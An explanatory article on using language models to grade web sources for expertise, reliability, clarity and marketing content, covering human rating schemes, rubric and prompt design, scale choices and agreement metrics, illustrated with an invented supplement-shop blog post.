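# Language models as graders of web sources: how they rate expertise, reliability, clarity and marketing content

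## What is being graded, and why is a language model given the job?

A grader is a language model used to score a web source against a rubric. The rubric is a list of criteria, with a scale for each and a description of what each score means. The user supplies a web address or the page's text, and the model returns a number for each criterion, usually with a short reason. Researchers use these scores to compare search systems, choose evidence for AI-written answers, and study which sites people and chatbots rely on.

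Take an invented case. A shop that sells sleep supplements has a blog post on whether magnesium helps people fall asleep. A researcher gives its address to a grader with four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and gets back something like this:

- Expertise, 2: the author has a name but no stated training in medicine or nutrition.
- Reliability, 3: the post describes two small trials correctly, then overstates what they found.
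- Clarity, 5: plain words, short paragraphs, an answer in the opening lines.
- Marketing content, 4: three links to the shop's own capsules and a discount code.

Expertise here means whether the author or publisher is qualified to speak on the subject, and reliability means whether a reader can depend on the page's statements being accurate. Clarity is how easily the intended reader can find and understand the content. Marketing content is material meant to sell or promote something, so a high score on that criterion means the page has a lot of it. A single overall mark for the magnesium post would be middling and would hide that the post is both very readable and written to sell.

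### Domain, page and claim

"Source" can mean a whole domain (everything the shop publishes), one page (the magnesium post) or one claim on that page (that magnesium shortens the time to fall asleep by some number of minutes). Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* and note that a credibility judgement is always about either a piece of content or whoever spreads it. Researchers often infer that a source is credible because its posts are, but it is riskier to infer that a page is good because its domain is.

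Matt Southern of the trade outlet Search Engine Journal repeats Google's example of an educational site with a good reputation that carries payday-loan reviews written by an outside company. The page should score poorly even though the domain would score high, because the reviews use the site's reputation to sell loans. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) covers this practice, and Google may now measure a section of a site independently of the rest. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), its ranking systems work mainly on single pages but also use some site-wide signals.

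A page's quality can also differ from its domain's without any abuse. Microsoft tells teachers that the Seattle Times has a perfect score from the rating company NewsGuard but still prints opinion pieces, which students need to recognise for themselves. Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, scores each outlet from a sample of its most prominent articles over several news cycles. The domain score is therefore a kind of average, which is little help in identifying the occasional bad page. Quality can vary within a page too, as when a careful page from a health agency contains one outdated dose.

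### The people who rated sources first

Google employs the largest group of raters, through outside vendors. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) gives the group's size as about 16,000 people, who together speak more than 80 languages. A rater works out what a page is for, checks whether it could do harm, and then rates it from Lowest to Highest according to how well it achieves its purpose. The rater considers the creator's first-hand experience and expertise, the authority of the creator and site, and, most importantly, how trustworthy the page is. Pages on health, money or safety must meet a higher standard.

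Rating a web page takes research. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, describes a rater assessing a carrot cake recipe. The rater considers whether the instructions are easy to follow, then searches for the author's cooking credentials, mentions on other food sites and reviews of the author's other recipes. Google uses the ratings in aggregate to test proposed changes to its ranking systems, not to move a page such as this recipe up or down in the search results. Sullivan counts 383,605 search quality tests in a single year.

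NewsGuard rates news and information sites. The journalist Steven Brill and the former Wall Street Journal publisher Gordon Crovitz launched it in March 2018, according to NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026). Its analysts apply nine pass-fail criteria worth a total of 100 points. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives 22 points for not publishing seriously false or misleading content at a significant level, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 for correcting errors. Criteria such as disclosing ownership and labelling advertisements earn fewer points. A site with 60 points or more is rated credible, in some cases with exceptions. NewsGuard gives no partial credit because, it says, that would not be feasible when people rate thousands of sites.

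Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) dates from 2015. Under its *Methodology*, a reviewer reads at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories per outlet and gives 0 to 10 penalty points in each of four categories: failed fact checks (40% of the total), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). An outlet with penalties of 4, 6, 7 and 6 in those categories scores 5.45, which MBFC labels "Mixed". Users of the data should be careful with MBFC's separate ten-point credibility rating, because up to three points come from political centrism and up to three more from traffic and age. Under the published scoring, a popular, long-established, centrist outlet with "Mixed" factual reporting scores 7, above the 6 needed for "High Credibility".

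Librarians instead taught readers to rate sources themselves. The best-known checklist is the CRAAP test from California State University, Chico, whose letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Authority is close to expertise, accuracy is close to reliability, and purpose includes whether a page exists to sell something. Students can use a checklist on any page they open, but this produces no shared set of scores.

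None of these schemes provides human scores for all four criteria in the magnesium example. NewsGuard awards 5 points if a site names its writers and gives contact details or biographies, which tests disclosure and only indirectly expertise. It awards 7.5 points for labelling advertisements clearly, regardless of how many the site carries. Neither NewsGuard nor MBFC scores how easy a page is to understand.

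### Why most of the web has no rating

Careful rating is slow. At NewsGuard, an analyst investigates the site and drafts a report, then contacts the publisher for comment if the site looks likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every report before publication, and the company revisits its ratings periodically. MBFC has people make every scoring decision and allows AI tools only for light copyediting.

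NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* gives a total of more than 35,000 sources, including television channels and podcasts. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 9,850 live sources in July 2026. Both totals are large for human work but tiny compared with the web. In a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission, NewsGuard cited an industry finding that the average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, so a single campaign can appear on more sites than NewsGuard has rated. Google says that the web has trillions of constantly changing pages and that people could not possibly rate them all.

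Raters prioritize widely used news sources. Those rated by NewsGuard account for over 95% of online engagement with news, and the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reports that the sites NewsGuard misses do not lean systematically to one political side. Outside news, coverage is thinner. Microsoft notes that NewsGuard usually doesn't rate government and university sites. Raters are also unlikely to have covered a supplement shop's blog or a hobbyist's page on boiler repair.

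### Scoring by software before language models

Earlier researchers tried to close the gap with credibility signals, which are observable features that serve as evidence of quality, such as a named author or a .gov address. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, listed more than 200 of them. *Evaluating Web Content Using the W3C Credibility Signals* (Avilés Podgurski, Zaczynska and Rehm, 2022) describes a system that measured 23 signals, most of them from that list. They included spelling errors, exclamation marks, clickbait headlines, emotional vocabulary and the domain ending. The system combined the signals using hand-set weights and counted very poor values double, on the theory that a bad page looks fine in most respects and clearly bad in only a few.

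The results were weak. Only two signals, emotional language and the domain ending, had a statistically significant relation to human ratings on both test collections. Having a named author showed no significant relation on either. On pages that people had rated from 1 to 5, the system picked the right score 28% of the time. Answering "4" every time would have been right 45% of the time, because 109 of the 242 pages had a rounded human rating of 4.

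*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, rates web sources by how often they get facts right, rather than by style or popularity. Sixteen extraction programs pulled simple facts out of web pages as subject, predicate and object, for example "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The paper defines a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

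Nobody has an answer key for billions of facts, so the team used a deliberately circular method. It gave every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8, and used those accuracies to estimate which facts were true, since a value found on many accurate sources is probably right. It then reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled.

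Extraction errors nearly ruin this approach. In the paper's worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya and two give none, but five error-prone extractors return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so counting votes gives a tie. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated each extractor's error rate along with each source's accuracy. Three of the extractors mostly agree with one another, so the model can attribute many of the incorrect "Kenya" results to the other two extractors rather than to the pages.

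The method used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. In a manual check of 100 high-scoring sites, 85 were judged trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank (Google's measure of a page's standing, based on the links pointing to it) above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are different things.

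The method was still limited. It scored fewer than 6% of the more than 2 billion pages in the collection, because the rest yielded too few facts. Twelve of the 100 sites checked by hand fell short because their extracted facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film's language being Hindi. Even a perfect count of correct facts would not show whether the magnesium post is readable or whether its author knows any medicine.

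A language model removes the need to build a separate detector for each quality. A company's instructions for human raters can go into the prompt almost unchanged, and the model can apply them in seconds, even to a page that no rating company will ever visit. It can also give a reason for each score that a person can check. The scores still need to be tested, usually by comparing them with reference ratings, which are human scores for the same pages.

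### Measuring agreement with human raters

Suppose a person and a model each score five invented pages for reliability, from 1 to 5. The best page gets rank 1, and tied pages share the average of their ranks.

| Page | Human score | Model score | Gap | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency on flu vaccines | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| University guide to mortgages | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
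| Newspaper travel article | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Supplement shop on magnesium | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Anonymous forum post on tax | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Here it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.8 points. The model's errors are all upwards, which this average alone does not show.

**Spearman rank correlation** compares how two sets of scores order the pages, ignoring the scores themselves. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). If d is the difference between a page's two ranks and n is the number of pages, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which is exact when there are no ties and very close here. The squared differences add up to 0.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.97. For comparison, the 23-signal system of Avilés Podgurski and colleagues reached 0.29 on its five-point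 pages.

**Kappa** measures how often two graders give exactly the same score, corrected for the matches expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The model matches the human on one page in five, so observed agreement is 0.2. The human used each score exactly once, so any score the model gives has a one-in-five chance of matching a human score drawn at random, and chance agreement is also 0.2. Kappa is therefore 0, although the correlation on the same table is 0.97. The program that always answers "4" would also get a kappa of 0, despite its 45% accuracy.

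Many researchers prefer a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The quadratic version compares the average squared gap between the paired scores (0.8 in the table) with the average squared gap from pairing every human score with every model score (4.0), which gives 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.8. Kappa can therefore be 0 or 0.8 for the same data, so readers need to know which version a paper used.

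**F1** applies when the scores feed a yes-or-no decision, such as accepting a page as reliable if it scores 4 or more. With that cut-off, the human accepts two pages, and the model accepts those two and one more. Precision, the share of the model's acceptances that the human shares, is 2/3. Recall, the share of the human's acceptances that the model finds, is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.8. It drops to 0.67 with a cut-off of 5 and rises to 0.86 with a cut-off of 3. Someone who wants only the best of the five pages could use this model, but someone who discards everything below 4 would keep a travel article that the human rejected.

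## How is a source-quality rubric written?

For a person and a model to agree on scores, the rubric must describe what each score means in enough detail that the model can apply it thousands of times without further explanation. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both the rubric and the prompts, so readers can see how the criteria were turned into instructions for the model. Jin, Liu and colleagues used the rubric to grade 3,996 of the web pages that chatbots and search tools returned for 100 queries.

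### Eight criteria with an anchor at every point

Three of the criteria concern a page's content, and the other five concern who published it, when, and in what form. A 5 is always the best score. The anchors, slightly shortened, are:

| Criterion | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the query | Full, direct answer | Minor details missing | On topic, misses the specific need | Shares keywords only | Irrelevant, or failed to load |
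| Factual accuracy | Cites primary sources | Fits the consensus, cites news | Plausible, no evidence given | Fringe theory, faulty logic or missing context | False, dangerous or debunked |
| Objectivity | Clinical, several viewpoints | Journalistic, admits counter-arguments | Opinionated but factual | Emotional triggers | Hate speech or fear-mongering |
| Freshness | Dated within 6–12 months | 1–2 years old, still valid | Undated | Clearly obsolete | Over 10 years old and now wrong |
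| Author accountability | Named, with checkable credentials | Named staff writer or reputable group | "Admin" or "Team" | No author where readers expect one | Fake persona |
| Ownership transparency | Address, phone, leadership and funding | Leaders' names, no contact details | Contact form, vague "About" page | No ownership details | Signs of deliberate hiding |
| Domain authority | Government, university, major news or long-standing brand | Established company or niche expert | Small site with no known reputation | Content farm or clickbait network | Known scam or disinformation |
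| Layout and advertising | No intrusive ads | Ads that leave the text clear | Auto-playing video, heavy selling | Pop-ups to dismiss | Unusable or malicious |

Two graduate students applied the rubric by hand to 45 pages and improved the wording where it was ambiguous. This tests the rubric's anchors with little effort, because two people who interpret an anchor differently will soon disagree about how to rate a real page.

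The rubric is still somewhat ambiguous. Suppose the magnesium post links to the two trials it describes but overstates what they found. On the accuracy scale, citing primary sources earns a 5 and faulty logic earns a 2, and the rubric has no rule for a page that does both. The conflict arises because the top three anchors mostly describe how well a page supports its claims, while the bottom two describe whether the claims are sound.

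The author criterion is also narrower than its name might suggest, because a 4 requires a name and a professional role but no knowledge of the subject. The writer of the magnesium post, who is named but has no stated training, could get a 4 here despite getting a 2 for expertise in the four-criterion example.

Jin and colleagues calculate the total by multiplying the three content scores by 1.5, adding the other five, and rescaling so that the maximum is 100. Suppose the magnesium post gets 5 for relevance, 4 for objectivity, 5 for freshness, 4 for its author, 5 for ownership, 3 for its domain and 4 for layout. With a 2 for accuracy, its total is (1.5 × 11 + 21) / 47.5, or 79 out of 100. With a 5 for accuracy, the total is 88. Both totals are high for a post written to sell capsules. The scale is also narrower than it seems, since a page with the worst score on every criterion still totals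 20.

### What the instructions for human raters contributed

Under the September 2025 edition of Google's rater guidelines, raters consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness (being a source that others turn to) and trust, together labelled E-E-A-T. Trust covers whether the page is accurate, honest and safe. A scam is a bad page even if the person behind it has a lot of experience.

Jin and colleagues cite the 2024 edition in support of their author and domain criteria, but their rubric departs from Google's approach in two ways. First, Google's raters search for what other people have written about a site. The SourceBench prompts supply only the page and some metadata, with no step for looking the site up elsewhere, so the model has to judge reputation from these or from memory. Second, Google tells raters to give the Lowest rating to harmfully misleading or untrustworthy pages, whereas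 the weighted total in SourceBench lets strengths make up for such serious weaknesses. A page with a 1 for accuracy, a 1 for domain authority and a 5 for everything else totals 79, the same as the magnesium post.

The librarians' CRAAP checklist has also found its way into a prompt. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrace*, describe a research agent, a system in which language models search the web repeatedly and write a report on what they find. One of the models reads each page and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of the checklist's five letters. The ends of the scales are:

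| Criterion | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | From the period that the question calls for | Wrong era, probably invalid by now |
| Relevance | Has figures, dates or names that a report could cite | No real connection, or the data are out of reach |
| Authority | Primary source, peer-reviewed, official or by a recognised expert | Anonymous, or self-published without an editor |
| Accuracy | Verifiable claims with citations | Unsupported, sensational or contrary to known facts |
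| Purpose | Educational or analytical, no commercial interest | Pushes an agenda or hides a conflict of interest |

The relevance anchor allows at most a 2 for a page that advertises ten years of market data without showing any of the values, however closely its topic matches. The agent needs facts it can cite, and a description of the data doesn't provide them.

The system then combines the five scores into two. The fit score is 0.30 × currency + 0.70 × relevance, and the credibility score is 0.40 × authority + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.25 × purpose. If the magnesium post gets 5 for currency and relevance, 2 for authority, 3 for accuracy and 2 for purpose, its fit is 5.0 and its credibility is 0.80 + 1.05 + 0.50 = 2.35. The post does far worse here than under SourceBench, mainly because selling and self-publication count against it.

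Zhao and colleagues average each score over the pages found for a topic and treat 3.5 as the pass mark. If the pages fit the question but lack credibility, the agent looks for the same information in a different kind of source, such as a journal article instead of a blog. If they are credible but off topic, it broadens the search. A single quality score would be middling in both cases, so the agent could not use it to choose between the two searches.

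### From rubric to prompt

A model cannot fill in a table of anchors until it has a page, some instructions and a format for its answer. Jin and colleagues divide the work among three separate calls to the model. In the first, they cast the model as a research evaluator and ask for relevance, accuracy and objectivity. In the second, it plays a "digital forensic auditor" and scores freshness, author, ownership and domain. The third call casts it as a user experience analyst and covers only layout and advertising. (Their main text describes two groups of criteria, but the appendix prints three prompts.)

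Each call has its own input fields. The first contains the query and the page's address, text and text length. The model needs the length because it should lower the relevance score of pages under 300 characters, unless they give a perfectly concise answer. The third call has the same fields except the query, because how cluttered a page is doesn't depend on what the reader wanted to know.

The second call includes the current date, which a model can't otherwise reliably know. To score freshness, the model first looks for the date of the last update and gives a 5 if it falls within the past year. If there is no update date, it uses the publication date, and if there is neither, it looks for clues in the text, such as the name of a recent graphics card. An article from 2012 with an update in 2025 gets a 5. That is sensible for a maintained reference page, but a site that changes its dates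 automatically would benefit just as much. The rubric also gives .gov and .edu addresses an automatic 5 for domain authority.

The model receives the full text of each page. In preliminary experiments, Jin and colleagues found that summarising pages or cutting them into chunks made the scores significantly less accurate, though they give no figures. This is probably because a summary keeps the claims but loses details a grader needs, such as the author's biography, the footnotes or a line disclosing affiliate links. Full pages take up much of the model's input limit, which is why the rubric is split up.

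Each of the three prompts also contains three or four few-shot examples, which are pages with scores already attached. One example pairs a technical question about Apache Mahout, a machine-learning library, with the library's official documentation. The page gets 5 for relevance, 5 for accuracy and 3 for objectivity, with a note that the text is clinical but full of boilerplate. The objectivity score conflicts with the anchors, which give clinical writing a 5 and opinionated writing a 3. A model grading a similar page could follow either the anchors or the example. Anyone writing a rubric should rescore the examples after the last change to the anchors.

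Examples can also guide the model where the scale lacks an anchor. No score on the freshness scale fits a page from 2019 that is still correct, because it is too old for a 4, has a date (unlike a 3) and is not obsolete. One of the examples gives a page from 2021 a freshness score of 2, so the model may infer that age alone lowers the score. The model's scores differed most from the human graders' on freshness, by 0.91 points on average, and this gap in the scale may be part of the reason.

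Finally, the model has to return a score and a short justification for each criterion in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. For the magnesium post, part of an invented answer might be:

`{"factual_accuracy": {"score": 2, "justification": "Cites two trials but overstates their results."}}`

The justification lets a person check the score against the page, but in this format it comes after the score. A language model writes its output in order, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, it chooses the score before explaining it. Swapping the two fields would take no extra work and would make the model set out its evidence before choosing a score.

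### Scores from a formula or a table

A formula can replace most of this. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DataRecycle*, describe a system that collects figures from the web, such as countries' solar capacity, and arranges them in tables. When sources disagree, the system gives more weight to those with a higher trust score:

T = σ(1.2c + 3.0d + 0.6o − 1.2)

Here c is the citation score, tanh((L + 2A) / 5), where L is the number of valid external links on the page and A is the number of academic references. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off, so five ordinary links give 0.76 and ten give 0.96. The density d is the share of words, excluding common ones such as "the", that are names or numbers. Objectivity, o, is 1 − |p|^1.5, where p is the text's emotional tone, which a small language model trained for that purpose rates from −1 to 1. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)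 turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

If the magnesium post has three external links and two academic references, names and numbers make up 20% of its words, and its tone is 0.5, then c is 0.89, d is 0.20 and o is 0.65, for a trust score of 0.70. A health agency's page with no links, 15% names and numbers, and a perfectly neutral tone would get 0.46. The shop scores higher because the formula counts its references but doesn't account for who wrote the page. Liu and colleagues say they took the idea of using citations from work on knowledge-based trust, but Dong and colleagues' method of that name estimated whether a source's facts were correct. Counting citations doesn't measure that, because a page can cite ten papers and misreport all of them.

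A formula has advantages. It gives the same page the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets users see and change the weights. Liu and colleagues varied each weight by 30% in either direction, and the resulting rankings all had a Spearman correlation above 0.98 with the original. The exact weights therefore matter little, though this test can't establish whether the ranking is right. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic, not a calibrated probability that a claim is correct.

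The scores still affect how much support each figure receives. In one example, three sources with trust scores of 80% report 8.872 gigawatts, and one with a score of 20% reports 2.34. Weighting the sources by trust score gives the larger figure 92% of the support, compared with 75% if every source counted equally.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses an even simpler method, a lookup table with a fixed score from 1 to 5 for each combination of subject and source type. On education, official bodies and peer-reviewed research get a 5, while journalism, wikis and education companies get a 3. Journalism gets a 4 on lifestyle topics, and companies get a 2 on science. Each score has a written reason that readers can dispute, and the scores don't depend on how a model reads a page. However, the best and worst company pages on a subject get the same score. The table would suit a study of which types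 of source chatbots rely on, but it can't help anyone choose between two sources of the same type on the same subject, such as two supplement shops.

### How long should the scale be?

The shortest scale has two points. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight models as checkers of the citations in AI-written research reports. To rate relevance, each model answers 1 if the page bears on the statement that cites it and 0 if it doesn't, and gives a written reason. A yes-or-no question is easy to explain and check, but it works less well for qualities that come in degrees. The magnesium post is partly reliable, so its score depends on how reliable the grader thinks a page must be to get a 1. Jin and colleagues defend their five-point scale by citing research at Pinterest in which finer scales did better than yes-or-no labels at judging search results.

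*AuthorityBench* (2026) uses a ten-point scale, from 0 to 9. In its simplest version, the model sees only a domain name and must return a number with no explanation. The prompt defines authority as credibility, professionalism, official certification or public recognition, but does not describe any of the ten points. Two models could therefore rank sites in the same order while one gives 6s where the other gives 8s, so their average scores would not be comparable.

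Another version in *AuthorityBench* drops the scale and asks which of two domains is more authoritative, so the model no longer needs a fixed idea of what a 6 means. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments, since 100 sites need 100 scores but form 4,950 pairs. The result is also only a ranking, which can show that one supplement shop is better than another but not whether either is any good.

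The finest-grained rubrics use a continuous scale. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small model trained to predict reliability as a decimal. Readers are given descriptions of three bands, low (0.1 to 0.3), middle (0.4 to 0.6) and high (0.7 to 1.0), so a page that scores 0.35 falls between two of them. The model's average error on 500 recent articles was 0.10, which is enough to move a page from the top of one band to the bottom of the next. The decimals are still useful for sorting pages, but the difference between 0.62 and 0.66 is too small to mean much.

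The right number of points on the scale depends on how the scores will be used. *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague et al., 2025) has a model search for expert advice on writing tasks, such as preparing an academic talk. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the search results for expertise and relevance, and the system keeps the top five. Ties are a problem here, because if eight results share the top score, the system has to choose five of them by something other than quality. A researcher who only wants to remove obviously bad pages can tolerate ties and would gain little from a ten-point scale.

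### Anchors for every point or only the ends

Describing only scores 1 and 5 is quick and keeps the prompt short, but each model must then decide what 2, 3 and 4 mean, and most real pages fall in that range. Zhao and colleagues publish the descriptions, or anchors, for the two end scores and put descriptions of the boundaries between neighbouring scores in the prompt. SourceBench has a full set of 40 anchors, so every score has a stated meaning. This adds text to every call and creates more places for a gap or a contradiction, as with freshness and the Mahout example.

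How a rubric defines its lowest and highest scores also affects how well it separates pages. In SourceBench, a 1 for the author requires a fake persona, and a 1 for ownership requires signs of deliberate hiding. Pages that bad are presumably rare in search results. All 12 systems average between 3.3 and 4.8 on every criterion, which suggests that graders mostly use the upper three points of the scale. A rubric for comparing respectable pages would work better with milder definitions of the low scores and finer distinctions near the top, while the severe definitions suit a rubric meant to catch scams.

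### One call or several

Sending all the criteria in one call takes the least compute, because the model reads the page only once. SourceBench makes three calls per page, or 11,988 calls for 3,996 pages. A separate call for each of its eight criteria would have taken 31,968. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* uses a separate call for each criterion. RAND, a research organisation, tested five designs for automatic graders of open-ended tasks, including both a single rubric and separate criteria.

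The reason to score each criterion in a separate call is to keep the scores independent. When a model scores several criteria in one answer, it writes each score with the earlier ones in view, so a good first impression may carry over. The results in SourceBench hint at this. Scores for relevance, accuracy and objectivity rise and fall together across pages, as do those for author, ownership and domain, and the model scores each of these groups in a single call. SourceBench attributes the correlations to the web itself, where credible domains, for instance, tend to disclose their owners. That is plausible, and the freshness scores support it. The model scores freshness in the same call as author, ownership and domain, yet it barely correlates with any of them, so sharing a call evidently doesn't force scores to move together. It might still strengthen a link that already exists, which could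 be tested by scoring a sample of pages both ways.

Some criteria don't need a model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* uses ordinary code to check whether a link works. The link passes if the server returns status 200, the web's standard signal for success. This check is fast and repeatable, but it can miss paywalls. Zhao and colleagues point out that many paywalled pages also return status 200 along with a teaser, so they have the model look for phrases such as "log in to view". A grader could use both methods, with code to find dead links and a model to find locked pages.

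### When the information is missing

The JSON format in SourceBench requires a whole number for every criterion, so the model can't mark a criterion as unknown. For domain authority, the middle score of 3 stands for a small site with no known reputation. A 3 could therefore describe a mediocre site or one the model has no information about.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) shows how a model may rate unfamiliar sites. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, rated gooddaytemple.com low because it could find no information about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates the site low, so the answer counts as correct, but the model's stated reason would apply equally to a good site that launched last month. The model rated witneygazette.com medium because it appeared to be a local newspaper, a judgment based on little more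 than the site's name.

A "cannot tell" option would distinguish pages the model cannot judge from pages it rates poorly, but it complicates averaging. Suppose a search tool cites ten pages, and six get a 5 while four get "cannot tell". The average is 5.0 if the four are left out, 4.2 if they count as 3s, and 3.4 if they count as 1s. Leaving them out favours tools that cite obscure sites, because pages the model cannot judge don't affect the average. It is safest to report the share of "cannot tell" answers next to the average. A model may also overuse the option on hard cases, so the prompt should say when it applies, for example when neither the page nor its metadata identifies the publisher.

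A publisher's failure to disclose its owner is itself informative. Under a rule that Jin and colleagues call "Null = Penalty", missing ownership information automatically lowers the score. Their rubric is more lenient about other missing details. A missing author leads to a 2 only where readers would expect an author to be named, and a missing date leads to a 3.

The penalty makes sense for a shop that takes card payments, but less for a hobbyist's page on boiler repair. Google allows for this in its guidelines by asking raters to judge whether a site gives enough information about itself for the page's purpose. It also tells raters that they will often find nothing about a small organisation's reputation, and not to count this for or against it.

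The grader can also penalize a site for omitting details that it publishes elsewhere. Many sites put their address and the names of their directors on a separate "About" page. If the program that collects the text fetches only the article, the prompt will lack ownership details that any visitor could find in one click. Zhao and colleagues avoid a similar mistake with locked pages by recording the barrier and leaving the page out of the averages, so that it doesn't lower them. For ownership, the program could fetch the "About" page as well and record whether it succeeded, so that the model would lower the score only when the program had searched for ownership details and found none.

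## How does a grader judge expertise?

A model can't test an author's knowledge, so it relies on the credentials that the page states, the institution behind it, and the domain or type of source. For the magnesium post, these are a named writer with no stated training, a supplement shop, and a commercial web address. These signals can conflict, as when a professor of sleep medicine writes for the shop or an intern writes a hospital's page on insomnia.

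Expertise also differs from fame and from accuracy. A researcher who has studied magnesium for twenty years may have a blog with fifty readers. Experts make mistakes, and an amateur can correctly copy a dose from an official leaflet. Expertise is worth scoring because it makes a page more likely to be right on points that the reader can't check. But a grader that lowers the expertise score for every error it finds counts those errors twice, since they already lower the reliability score.

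### Most health pages name no author

Stated credentials are the most direct signal, but many pages have none. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) drew 100 questions at random from a Google collection of common health searches. On January 11, 2026, they asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro each question and requested sources with links, which produced 615 usable sources. They recorded who wrote each page, who published it, how the publisher vetted it, and which technical features might help an AI system find it. The signals included the author's credentials, a statement of medical review, references, the date, and a site-prominence score from Moz, which sells search-marketing software.

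A program collected the pages, and Claude, a language model from Anthropic, coded them using the written definitions. The researchers filled in missing fields and sorted the publishers into eight types by name and affiliation. When they couldn't tell whether a site was a commercial health site or a small medical practice, they classed it as commercial if its Moz score, a measure of prominence, was above 45.

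Of the 615 sources, 64.7% named no author, 28.3% gave only a name, and 7.0% gave a name with credentials. Statements that a medical professional had reviewed the page were most common on commercial health sites such as Healthline and WebMD, where they appeared on 71.1% of pages, compared with 13.4% of government pages and 11.4% of journal sources. A grader that rewards only visible signs of review would therefore favour WebMD over the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

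Some of the coding looks doubtful. A fifth of the 35 journal sources were coded as having no references, although nearly every journal article has a reference list. The program may have missed the lists or reached only an abstract. Jacques and colleagues do not report how often Claude's coding matched a person's.

The study's main result is that 75.7% of the sources ChatGPT cited came from established institutions, a group that includes Wikipedia (10.7% of all sources) and news outlets (0.8%). Without these two, the share is 64.2%. The study didn't compare the cited pages with pages ChatGPT found but didn't cite, so it can't show whether ChatGPT prefers institutions or they just dominate health searches.

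The missing author names are the more useful finding for a grader. Sixty-one of the sources came from Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that signs many of its pages "Mayo Clinic Staff". Under Jin and colleagues' author criterion, a grader could treat this byline as a reputable group, which earns a 4, or as an anonymous team, which earns a 3. Neither score reflects what the hospital's doctors know, so the grader also has to consider the institution.

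### Four tests of the .gov and .edu rule

A web address is the easiest clue to the institution behind a page, and Jin and colleagues rely on it in their rubric, which automatically gives .gov and .edu addresses a 5 for domain authority. *AuthorityBench* defends high scores for such addresses on the ground that only official government and educational bodies can register them. The prompt that Jin and colleagues give the model lists "Gov/Edu" in the description of a 5 but omits the automatic rule, so the model could still choose another score. Four invented pages show where the rule works and where it fails.

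A first-year student explains black holes on a personal page hosted by an American university. The rule gives the page a domain score of 5, although the university neither wrote nor checked the page. A 5 instead of a 3 adds only 4.2 points out of 100 to the rubric's weighted total. The error matters far more to someone who uses the domain score alone to measure expertise.

Suppose a finance ministry claims on its official site that its tax cut paid for itself. The ministry employs economists and is the best source on what the government's policy is, so a 5 for the institution's expertise is reasonable. But the ministry has an interest in the answer, so the 5 shouldn't be taken as support for the claim. The rubric needs to account for this conflict of interest under objectivity and accuracy.

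The rule favours American institutions. Read literally, it doesn't cover a British university's guide to asthma, because British university addresses end in .ac.uk. The model may still recognise the university and give it a 5, but it may not. The rule also leaves out Britain's National Health Service, the most-cited government source in the ChatGPT study with 33 citations, because its nhs.uk address contains neither .gov nor .edu. A longer list of endings would help with Britain and Japan but not with Germany, where universities use the same .de ending as shops.

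Suppose a kidney specialist writes about kidney stones on her personal blog. The rubric gives a "niche expert" a 4 for domain authority and a working blog with no known reputation a 3, so her domain score depends on whether the model recognizes her. If she links to her credentials, she gets a 5 on the separate author criterion. Scoring the author and the domain separately works well here because her knowledge counts even though her site is obscure.

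### Scoring subject and source type together

The .gov and .edu rule ignores what a page is about. The lookup table in *Verified Misguidance* takes this into account, with a row for each of ten subjects. Six of the rows are:

| Subject | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
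| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

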